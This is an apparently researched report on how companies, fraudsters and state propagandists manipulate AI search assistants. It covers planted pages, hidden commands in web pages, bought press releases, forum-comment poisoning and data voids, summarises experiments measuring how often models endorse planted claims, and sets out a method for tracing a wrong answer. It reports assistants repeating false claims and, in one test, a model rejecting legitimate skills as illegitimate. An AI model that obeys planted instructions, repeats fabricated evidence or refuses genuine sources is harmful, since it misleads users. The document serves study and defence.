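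Companies use the same method to sell things, often by publishing a top-ten list with their own product in first place. Germain told Scientific American that a recent study found ChatGPT cites such a list about 44% of the time when someone asks for the best of something. He did not name the study, so the figure is only a rough indication that the practice is common.

A company may honestly rank its own accounting software as the best, but an assistant that repeats the ranking without saying who wrote it hides the seller's interest from the reader. The developer can prevent this by having the assistant name the seller as the source.

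Some of the commercial claims are more dangerous. Gizmodo's examples from Germain's reporting include a brand of cannabis gummies that got the false claim that its products are "free from side effects" into an AI answer. Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, and about companies that sell gold for US retirement accounts, came directly from press releases for the firms they recommended.

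Press releases are useful for manipulating AI answers because they gain credibility from the sites that republish them. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a consultant who paid about $80 for a press release calling his new book on search optimization, *Get Found*, a bestseller. Hundreds of sites carried it, including those of the Associated Press and Yahoo. When the marketer Edward Sturm searched for bestselling books on the subject, Google's AI Overview recommended *Get Found* and cited the copies as evidence. A reader who sees the claim on several news sites might take it as confirmed, even though every copy came from the author's press release. The search provider is well placed to notice this because its index contains all the copies. The news sites also share some of the blame for publishing paid claims where readers and search engines expect journalism.

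This approach follows advice that marketers were already giving in 2024. In The Guardian's *The chatbot optimisation game* (2024), Viola Eva, the founder of the marketing firm Flow Agency, said that visibility in chatbots depends on mentions by third parties such as news outlets and forums. Following this advice can be honest, since a good product earns such mentions, but an assistant may not distinguish earned mentions from bought ones.

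Companies can also hide instructions for the assistant in a page, for example to remember the company as a trusted source and recommend it in later conversations. Sturm considers this more dangerous than press releases because the author can stay anonymous. It also shifts responsibility towards the assistant's developer, because a search engine may rank the page fairly for the text that human visitors see, and better ranking would not stop the assistant from obeying hidden commands.

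A Google spokesperson told Phan Nay that the company has "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and described the work as a cat-and-mouse game. Google also said it had cracked down on low-quality lists that promote particular brands. In May 2026 it added manipulation of AI answers to its spam policy. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google called this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Germain says he found someone else using his trick on the same day.

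Sturm also believes that fear of defamation suits, or of being blacklisted by search engines, keeps most marketers from spreading outright lies. That seems plausible for companies that want to stay in business. If so, penalizing authors can do more against commercial manipulation than against fraud, where the author is usually out of reach.

### Politics

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 but wrote little of its own. It republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies on sites that seem independent of one another.

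In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ten AI assistants repeated false claims spread by the Russian network. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the assistants, which included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of the answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. Some of the answers that debunked a claim still cited the misleading sites.

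The audit does not support the many headlines that said chatbots spread Russian propaganda a third of the time. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew to be false and that the network had promoted, so we can infer little from the result about answers to ordinary questions on politics or the war in Ukraine. The figure is better understood as the failure rate on a set of hard questions.

NewsGuard's explanation is deliberate manipulation of the models, sometimes called "LLM grooming". Sadeghi (2026), who co-wrote the audit at NewsGuard and now works at the security company Alethea, writes in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* that the network flooded the web so that models would absorb its claims and repeat them as fact. This could happen through training or retrieval.

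Accountability depends heavily on how the claims reach the assistants. Only the developer can act on claims that come through training, by filtering its training text and perhaps training a new model, whereas either company can block the 150 domains today if the claims come through retrieval. At least some of the repetition involved retrieval. Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that seven of the assistants cited Pravda articles directly, and a current link to an article usually comes from a search. Training could also be a cause, especially for answers without citations.

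Other researchers doubt that deliberate grooming explains most of the repetition. They attribute it mainly to data voids, which can form around any obscure rumour that few reputable journalists cover. They see the uneven quality of online information as the greater danger, and would address it with more reliable reporting on neglected subjects. These researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and narrow, and warn that overstating the power of hostile states could distract from the data voids.

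NewsGuard's earlier results give the data void explanation some support. In July 2024 it tested claims from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516, which used fake American local newspapers such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ten leading models repeated those claims 31.75% of the time. That is close to the 33.5% for Pravda, although the two operations published in different ways. If Pravda's millions of articles were the main cause, one might expect assistants to repeat its claims noticeably more often. The comparison is weak because the claims and model versions differed, but it suggests that assistants repeat such claims roughly a third of the time, whoever spreads them. It also gives no sign that developers had fixed the problem between the two tests.

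Germain's experiment also suggests that one page can be enough for a topic with no other coverage. He got ChatGPT and Google to repeat a claim by publishing it on a single page of a site that few people visit. Pravda's volume may instead matter because a network that publishes millions of articles will, by accident or design, cover many topics that nobody else has written about.

So the two explanations are compatible, because propagandists have a reason to publish and data voids allow what they publish to reach an answer. But they differ on who should act first. If deliberate manipulation is the main problem, search providers and developers should identify and exclude the network's sites, and governments might treat the operators as hostile actors. If data voids are the main problem, blocking 150 domains helps only until somebody else fills the same gaps. News organisations and fact-checkers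 would then need to publish on the neglected claims, and developers would need their assistants to tell users when they have found little reliable evidence.

A more informative audit would compare assistants' answers about similar false claims that do and don't have good coverage elsewhere. If assistants repeated the network's version even when reliable articles were easy to find, that would favour NewsGuard's explanation. If they did so only when such articles were missing, the lack of coverage would explain most of the problem.

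One documented route runs through Wikipedia and does not depend on a void in search results. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from the disinformation research group DFRLab, found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. Many assistants draw on Wikipedia, and a claim there looks far more trustworthy than one on an unknown news site. The same investigation found that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content without disclosing the network's links to Russia, even when the reports they cited alongside it documented those links. Developers are responsible for that omission, whatever the reason for the ranking.

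### Whether the page also ranked high in ordinary search

To support a claim against the search provider, an investigator needs to know whether the manipulated page also ranked near the top of the provider's ordinary results. If it did not, the assistant developer's choice of queries or sources is the more likely cause.

The audits rarely recorded whether the pages also ranked in search. Netcraft, Podqi and NewsGuard tested what the assistants answered, and the reports on their work give no matching search results from the same day. An exception is a fake brand page that Netcraft found in 2025. KnowBe4's *AI-Generated Summaries Mistakenly Suggest Phishing Sites* quotes Netcraft as stressing that the page surfaced because Perplexity recommended it, not through search optimization. Still, some index must have contained the page or its address, unless the model guessed the address.

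| Case | Did the page also rank high in ordinary search? | Who could most easily have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake downloads for PC owners (OC3D) | Yes, through manipulated search results | Search provider |
| Fake support numbers (Globes) | Apparently, in some cases | Search provider, developer and the sites that hosted the posts |
| Invented hot dog championship (Gizmodo) | Probably, since almost nothing else covered the topic | Developer |
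| Fake brand page in Perplexity, 2025 (KnowBe4) | No, according to Netcraft | Developer |
| Phishing links, 2026 (Netcraft) | Not tested | Unclear, except Microsoft for Copilot |
| Risky shops (Landymore) | Not tested | Developer, at least for the missing warnings |
| "Bestselling" book (Phan Nay) | Not reported | Google, which ran both the search and the summary |
| Pravda network (The Decoder) | Not tested | Depends on whether the claim came from training or search |

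## How often assistants repeat manipulated results in experiments

Netcraft, NewsGuard and the other auditors could not see which search results the models had read, so they could not tell whether a more careful model would have left the bad page out. Researchers can test this by fetching a genuine list of search results, adding or substituting pages they wrote themselves, and giving the same altered list to several models. Any consistent difference between the answers then comes from the model or the software around it.

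### Retrieving, citing and endorsing a page

An assistant *retrieves* the fake help desk's page when a search returns the page and the model reads it. It *cites* the page when its answer links to it, even in a warning. It *endorses* the page when it tells the passenger to call the number.

Citing planted content and repeating it often don't happen together. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted invented facts in posts on public websites and recorded what ten AI search tools did with them. Once Perplexity had started citing the posts about one invented concept, it linked to them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated the planted facts. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeated them in 23 of 35. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that five of Gemini's 168 answers used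 planted content without linking to it. Counting citations would overstate the harm in Perplexity's case and miss those five Gemini answers.

The distinction also helps to divide responsibility. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, split the chance that an answer names a planted product into two factors:

chance of naming the product = chance that the search returns the altered page × chance that the model names the product after reading it

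For Co-STORM, an open-source program that researches a question and writes a report, the two figures were 60.6% and 50.6%, which multiply to 30.7% overall. The first factor depends mostly on the search provider and the second on the developer. Some published rates cover only the second factor, so they look much higher than the rate a user would experience.

Early research focused on visibility. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in 2024. They gave a model a fixed set of pages and measured how rewriting one of them changed its prominence in the answer. According to Guerra and colleagues, adding citations raised the visibility of pages in fifth place by up to 115.1%. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) values that work as much for making visibility in AI answers measurable as for its numbers. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian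 Tramèr then showed that text on a web page could bias search assistants towards a product of the attacker's choice, an attack they called preference manipulation. They pointed the models at pages they had made, so they did not test whether an ordinary search would find those pages.

Later researchers have asked whether a model endorses a false claim, how models compare when given the same evidence, and whether a planted page reaches the model.

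### Thirteen models on the same results

Chen and colleagues made the closest comparison of models. They wrote 44 questions asking for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each question picked a brand for an imaginary attacker to promote. They saved real Google results for the questions and replaced either the first result or the top three with fabricated pages. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, a total of 308 cases. A language model judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's brand.

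Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's brand in its 264 manipulated cases, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it twice. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4% of cases, and the average across the 13 models was 13.4%. The rate also varied widely with the kind of manipulation.

| What the attacker's pages contained | Average endorsement rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands addressed to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
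| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages, with later ones citing earlier ones | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. A trained model can recognise a command such as "recommend this product" as something to ignore, but a page of false evidence contains no command. The difference is clearest in hidden text, where Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the brand in 2.3% of cases when the text gave orders and in 18.2% when text hidden in the same places stated false facts.

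Agreement between different pages was more persuasive than repetition. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the brand 39% of the time with one supporting page, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same page two or three times made almost no difference, and it did not matter much whether the three planted pages were at the top, middle or bottom of the list. A fraudster may therefore succeed by getting several different pages onto the list, even if none ranks first. The Dark Sourcery attackers created this kind of false agreement by scattering fake phone numbers across forums and university sites.

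Even a failed attack could influence the answer. A second score, from 0 to 1, measured how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's claim. With the three linked pages, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the brand scored at least 0.3.

Cheaper models also seem to endorse the brand more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is cheaper than Sonnet, endorsed it in 12.5% of cases. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 6.4% of cases, against 0.8% for the larger GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek's cheaper model did worse than its larger one. Chen and colleagues warn that people on cheaper tiers can get a less safe model without knowing it. A developer that puts a cheap model behind a free assistant can measure this difference, but the passenger has no way to do so.

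The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages might be coordinated and used the remaining pages to answer. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, which suggests it relied on what it had learned in training. Relying on training works for questions about established products but offers less protection when the answer is new or obscure.

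Chen and colleagues also asked both models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer all ten times. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, it recommended the skill all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a fake skill, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten clean cases, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as illegitimate. With another assistant, Hermes Agent, it rejected the fake skills without rejecting genuine ones, though the clean test had only three cases.

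An airline's refund number may be more like an unfamiliar skill than an established product, since a model's training data may not include a current number to compare with the page. If so, GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% understates the passenger's risk. Claude's behaviour also has a drawback, because a model that treats everything as suspect might withhold the airline's real number.

The study's main weakness is that it assumes the attacker has already succeeded in search. The first search always returned planted pages, so the rates measure only what happens after a ranking failure. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the fake pages, judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. To check for bias, Chen and colleagues had Claude rewrite some of the pages and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of the answers. The pattern held, and the two judges agreed on every answer in the sample.

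The zero failure rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also needs some caution. Even if the 264 cases were independent, zero failures would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1%. And nobody had tailored the pages to that model, as a patient fraudster could.

### One bad page among the real ones

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher rates with a weaker form of manipulation. The researchers tested 17 models on 300 questions. For each question, they generated one unreliable page and placed it after five real Google results. The pages covered five risks: misinformation, bias, disguised advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions. A model failed if its answer showed the bad effect the page was designed to produce.

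GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the time when the software searched once and the model had to write from the results. It failed 77.8% of the time when it could choose to run up to three searches, and 57.4% in a "deep research" set-up that split the question into parts and searched in rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in only 4.6% of cases in the set-up with optional searches. Both the developer's software and the choice of model within it can therefore greatly affect the failure rate. Across the models, misinformation caused the most failures and hidden instructions relatively few, consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings.

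Much of the benefit of deep research came from searching more. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini run up to nine searches and stop early, it failed 74.3% of the time. When they forced it to use all nine, the rate fell to 36.7%. Nine searches cost about nine cents at Anthropic's price.

That result probably overstates how much extra searching helps, though. Dong and colleagues planted the bad page only in the first search, so every later search returned real results. If a fraudster had filled the web with copies of a fake number, those pages would appear in later searches too, and Chen and colleagues found that endorsement becomes more likely as the number of distinct false pages grows.

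The high failure rates result partly from how Dong and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave the bad answer with the planted page but not without it. This removes questions that would have tested nothing, but also pages too weak to mislead even a small model. Dong and colleagues say the rates show susceptibility under controlled conditions, not how often deployed assistants fail. GPT-4.1-mini, which had the worst result, also wrote the pages and judged the answers, though human reviewers agreed with its judgments more than 95% of the time. Most of the tests date from September 2025, so the models are now old.

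To see how often unreliable pages turn up when nobody has planted them, Dong and colleagues also collected 8,933 highly ranked results for questions like those ordinary users ask. Of these, 4.3% came from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow articles to earn advertising money) or similar sites. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, also without an attacker, turning on search changed a model's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

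### Thirteen words in a forum comment

A fraudster can comment on a popular page instead of setting up a website. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this by running 176 questions through three open-source research programs, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast or Amazon subscription. The programs kept retrieving the same user-written pages, mostly on Reddit, even when the wording of the question changed. Questions about cancelling Comcast returned the most such pages, which is worrying for anyone looking for customer support.

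For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that a program retrieved most often and added about 13 words to the end promoting something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. To avoid polluting Reddit, they inserted the words into the search results before the program received them. The altered page reached the programs in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the fictional product. Across all runs, the rate for Co-STORM was 30.7%.

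Thirteen words can have such a large effect partly because the model reads very little else from the page. Reddit blocks many automated visits, so the programs often receive only a snippet of about 25 words, and the planted sentence makes up a large share of it. Yet when Zhang and colleagues supplied whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread still named the product.

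Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the snippet but named the product only about half the time. When the altered page reached them, the programs recommended a fake roadside assistance company in 67% to 100% of reports and a fake cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the roadside company fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while models are more cautious about recommending an unknown currency. A fake airline phone number would probably fit just as naturally into a thread about cancelled flights.

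These rates may not carry over to commercial assistants. All three programs wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model. The researchers could not intercept the searches of commercial products, so they could only count the sources those products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The same forum comment would therefore have many more chances to influence Gemini's reports, unless OpenAI's product reads such pages without citing them.

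### Tests on the live web

All the experiments so far assumed or simulated the search. To find out whether a real search would bring a planted page to an assistant, researchers have to publish the page and wait.

In April 2026 Liu's team at Fudan University posted 27 articles about an invented concept, an opinion on an existing subject and a fictional product. The team used ordinary accounts on nine public sites that AI search tools often cite, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question site Zhihu. Within seven days, eight of the ten tools tested had cited the invented concept, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search. Only three tools cited the opinion, and only three cited the product (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*).

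That summary fits the first experiment but not the follow-up, in which Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including foods, places and products, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one tool's answers, and the number of tools that cited a topic ranged from zero to eight. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the posts and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. Because results varied so much between invented topics, the gap between one concept that reached eight tools and one product that reached three may be mostly chance. The weak result for the opinion is easier to explain, since many other pages already discussed the subject.

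The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the tools often cited always appeared before a similar article on a rarely cited site. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get noticed. A WordPress site that the team hosted got no citations within a week, even with 40 posts.

The team deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the invented concept. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fictional scientific method. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within an hour Doubao had cited one and repeated its invented details. We can't infer the usual success rate from one purchase, but it shows how low the price can be.

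Liu and colleagues counted whether planted details appeared in an answer, not whether the assistant presented them as true. Their questions also named the invented subjects, which guarantees a data void. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, deliberately created data voids and examined more closely how the planted pages were used in answers. They published one page on each of 56 invented topics and put three versions of a question about each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in some form in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page expressed any doubt about it. Sceptical questions produced more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out.

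The age and indexing of the website had by far the largest effect. Pages on an established domain more than six years old appeared most often. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared less often, and pages on new sites that they had not submitted appeared in none of 135 answers. This may explain why Germain's claim about hot dogs spread from his personal website while 40 posts on Fudan's WordPress site went unnoticed. It also supports the case for holding search providers partly responsible, since a page can't do harm unless a search index includes it.

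Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the three assistants, which each included the planted page in about 30% of answers. But the rates differed widely by site. When the page was on the established domain, Gemini included it in 78.3% of answers and ChatGPT in 38.4%. On the new sites submitted to Google, Gemini's rate was 14.3% and ChatGPT's 42.9%. Each assistant searched in its own way, so these differences could come from the index, the queries or the model. Isolating the model's effect requires a controlled experiment rather than a live test.

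In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined features of both methods. They created 80 fictional brands and published six versions of each brand's product page, an original and five rewrites that each used a different GEO technique. All six versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price. The researchers gave the six addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. If the assistants had no preference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. Pages rewritten with CORE, which repeatedly adjusts the text according to how models rank it, came first 76.3% of the time on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini.

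Most models favoured CORE's version, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions and reviews in plain text, ranked it last on average and most often preferred the original. Kong and colleagues did not establish why. Claude may have treated CORE's additions as suspicious, or it may have different preferences.

Supplying the addresses removes search from the test, so these results do not show that CORE would help a page rank. The researchers also used feedback from ChatGPT's rankings while preparing the pages, which may have improved CORE's results on ChatGPT. This is realistic, because a marketer or fraudster can also rewrite a page until ChatGPT prefers it.

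Kong and colleagues' results also cast doubt on adding statistics, one of the original GEO techniques. An automatic check flagged all 80 descriptions that used it for numbers that the product specifications did not support. A marketer who asks a model to add statistics to a page may get invented ones without intending to deceive anyone. Guerra and colleagues found no significant effect from a set of five GEO features that included statistics and citations. They could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller gain.

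### What a developer can fix

When one model endorses a false claim and another rejects it after reading the same results, the developer of the first could have prevented the error. The gap between 0% and 31.4% in Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore weakens any defence that blames the search provider alone. The developer of the passenger's assistant would have to explain why it chose a model that endorses false claims other models reject, or why it did not add a check.

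Adding a warning to the model's instructions is the simplest safeguard, but its effect varies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a prompt that told models to scrutinise and compare sources cut MiniMax M2.7's endorsement rate from 17.4% to 6.1%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 31.4% to 24.6%. Dong and colleagues found a simple reminder about unreliable websites largely ineffective.

Asking a model to inspect the results before answering worked better. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the separate task of finding unreliable pages, it caught 44.2% of them, and removing those pages roughly halved the failures. The same model had repeated the claims on such pages when asked to answer the question. So the developer could make a model it already uses more cautious by adding a separate checking step.

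A safeguard that works for one model may not work for another. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw's standard software. For pages posing as institutions, DeepSeek's endorsement rate fell by 11.4 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 31.8. Safeguards can also make reports worse. Zhang and colleagues could stop their attack by discarding all user-written pages, but the reports suffered because forums often hold practical advice that appears nowhere else.

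None of these experiments shows every model endorsing the same polished false page. If every model did, it would be hard to blame any single developer for its choice of model, and only better ranking or additional sources could supply the truth. Data voids come closest to this. All three assistants that Guerra and colleagues tested repeated claims from planted pages, and a more cautious model would have had no reliable page to use instead. Dong and colleagues note that their filter mostly caught pages with barely disguised faults, so better forgeries would probably get past it.

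If every page the search returns gives the passenger the fraudster's number, even the most careful model can't find the airline's real number in those pages. It can only warn the passenger or decline to answer. For the passenger to get the right number, the search provider has to rank the airline's own page, or the developer has to make the assistant look somewhere else. But the developer would still be responsible if the assistant gave no warning, and most of the answers in Guerra and colleagues' test gave none.

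## Tracing a wrong answer to the step that failed

In the controlled experiments, researchers knew what each model had read, so they could tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad search result or the model's own error. Someone investigating the passenger's complaint starts with only a wrong number and a link. They need to save a record of how the assistant produced the answer, check each step in order, and then rerun the question, changing one part at a time.

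### Saving the record

| What to save | What it helps to settle | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with the time, place and account | Whether personal details changed the search | Passenger |
| The queries the model wrote | Whether the model searched for the right thing | Developer |
| The ranked results, with the engine and the time | Whether the model could have found the airline's own page | Developer and search provider |
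| The passages the model read | Whether the model had a whole page or only a line of it | Developer |
| The answer, with the full address of each citation | Which pages supposedly support the number | Passenger |

The passenger should also save a copy of the cited page the same day, because the fraudster may change or delete it.

A business that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models can keep much of this record itself. According to OpenAI's guide to its web search tool, a developer can request every URL the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. The tool's output also shows when the model opened a page or searched within one, and usually includes the search queries. The older Chat Completions interface doesn't provide a complete list of sources, so an airline whose chatbot uses it would have less evidence after a complaint.

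An investigator who retypes the question from memory may test a different search from the one behind the wrong answer, because even small changes in wording can change the sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compares the sources behind Google's AI Overviews on a scale where 1 means the same sources in the same order. Two runs of an identical query scored 0.69 on average, and cosmetic changes to the wording lowered the score to 0.49.

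### Checking whether any page contains the number

The investigator next opens the cited pages and looks for the fraudster's number, including versions disguised with emojis or unusual characters. If no cited page contains it, the investigator checks the pages that the model read but did not cite. If those pages do not contain it, the model failed at synthesis, and the search provider's ranking did not supply the number. The distinction also matters in court. According to Zeller, in *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*, a Munich court held Google liable in May 2026 for claims that the court found in none of the sources.

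Citations alone often can't show which step failed, because many answers contain claims that their citations don't support. The New York Times had the AI startup Oumi test this on Google's AI Overviews, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check the overview's claims against the cited passages.

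The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among correct answers, the share that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. By these figures, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. If an overview gave the right date for a battle but added a true detail from the model's training, Oumi would count it as not fully supported. Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's corrected version of the questions. That answers the complaint about errors better than the one about realism. Oumi has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for building models like the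 one that did the checking.

The more serious limit for tracing is that Oumi checked only the passages that each overview highlighted in its sources. Gemini may have read the rest of the page, or other pages that it did not cite. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the full text of the cited pages and found support for 89% of them, against Oumi's 67%. The questions and the judging models also differed, but checking whole pages instead of passages probably explains much of the gap. Even with whole pages, Xu and colleagues found that only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

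The number could also come from a page that the model read but didn't cite. One group of researchers defines the "attribution gap" as the number of relevant pages a model visited minus the number it cited. They measured it in almost 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. On a typical question, Google's and Perplexity's models each left about three relevant pages uncited.

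OpenAI's models left only 0.18 pages uncited, but the researchers doubt that they were better at giving credit. About 7% of the pages the models cited were missing from their own search logs, which suggests that the logs were incomplete. The models are now old, and the researchers did not test whether the citations were accurate. An investigator who reads only the cited pages could wrongly conclude that a model invented a number it took from an uncited page.

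### Looking for the airline's own page

If a page that the model read does contain the fake number, the investigator should check whether the airline's contact page was in the same results. If it was, the model chose badly, and the developer has to explain why. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) gives an example without any fraud. The correct answer to one question was Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India. The search returned three of the four pages known to hold the evidence, but the model instead opened a page that listed the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

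If the airline's page was missing from the results, either the query or the ranking may be at fault. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a misdirected query from a sensible query that fails to bring up the evidence. To tell them apart, the investigator can send the same engine a plain query, such as the airline's name and "customer service number". If the airline's page now comes first, the developer's model wrote a bad query. If the page still ranks below fake help desks, the search provider's ranking failed.

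If the page doesn't appear at all, a search limited to the airline's own site will usually show whether the engine has indexed it. If it hasn't, the investigator should try other engines. If another engine has indexed the page, the first one has a gap in its index, perhaps because the airline blocked its crawler. If no engine has indexed it, the query is probably a data void, which the airline could have filled.

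Chatbots can keep making errors after someone fills a data void. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and several gave misinformation both times. A data void may explain the earlier errors. An investigator would have to look for another cause of the later ones, such as slow indexing, a low ranking for the article, or a model that used the false version instead.

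A wrong answer can come from any of several steps, so an investigation should not start by suspecting just one. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested models on 288 questions whose answers had recently changed, such as who runs a company, and sorted the failures by hand. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, bad queries caused 43.7% of the failures, outdated or inadequate sources 40.1%, and misuse of good evidence 16.2%. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analyses 200 errors that a research system made on standard test questions, and attributes 32.5% to retrieval and 31.0% to the model answering wrongly despite having the right evidence. Kale's questions needed only a simple lookup, which may be why the models misused evidence less often. Neither test focused on pages written to deceive.

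### Replaying the question with one part changed

Even in a complete record, the step that looks odd may not have caused the error. To test this, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (*When Failures Propagate*, 2026) gave a model questions that require three searches in a row, deliberately damaged one search, and let the model carry on. When the final answer was wrong, they used several methods to work out which search they had damaged.

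In one method, a language model read the whole record, along with the correct answer, and tried to identify the damaged search. It succeeded in 26% of cases when the first search was damaged, 25% when the second was and 43% when the third was. Guessing among the three searches would do about as well.

Pothuru and colleagues also ran a test closer to the airline case, in which they changed one fact in an otherwise relevant page. They then repaired each search in turn to see whether the answer became correct. When they left the other searches unchanged, this method identified the damaged search 88% of the time if it was the first and 59% if it was the second. When they let the model redo everything after the repair, the figures were 92% and 14%. The 14% may be so low because they always repaired the first search before the second. A model that searches again may find the correct fact by itself,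 in which case the method wrongly identifies the first search as the damaged one.

An investigator can replay the airline question in two ways. Giving the model the saved results without the fake page tests whether that page was necessary for the error. Letting the assistant search again from the start shows what another passenger would get, but the later searches may change too.

A test meant to change one part of the system can easily change several. When Kale ran the same models on results from Google's search service instead of their built-in search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Better search may not explain the whole gain, because Kale's software also sent the original question as the query, took only the top two results and had the model summarise them before answering. Kale warns that this was not a controlled comparison of search quality.

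### Dividing the error between the engine and the model

Suppose the developer reruns the passenger's question 100 times with its current search engine, A, and its current model, M. It then tries another engine, B, another model, N, and both together. These invented figures show how many of the 100 answers contained the fraudster's number:

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 40 | 12 |
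| Engine B | 5 | 2 |

Changing both the engine and the model prevents 38 of the 40 wrong answers. Changing only the engine prevents 35, and changing only the model prevents 28. These add up to more than 38 because either change would prevent many of the same errors. Whichever part the developer changes first therefore gets most of the credit.

The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, solves this by averaging each part's effect over every possible order of change:

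| Order | Effect of the engine | Effect of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine first | 40 − 5 = 35 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 38 |
| Model first | 12 − 2 = 10 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 38 |
| Average | (35 + 10) ÷ 2 = 22.5 | (3 + 28) ÷ 2 = 15.5 | 38 |

The engine accounts for 22.5 of the 38 avoidable points, or 59%, and the model for 15.5. But 100 runs are too few to be sure that the engine contributed more, because the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points.

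The method also works for individual pages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses it to measure how much each retrieved document affected an answer. In the airline case, that could show whether the model relied more on the fake help desk or on a forum post that repeated its number. Each extra part doubles the number of combinations to test, so two parts need four combinations and six documents need 64.

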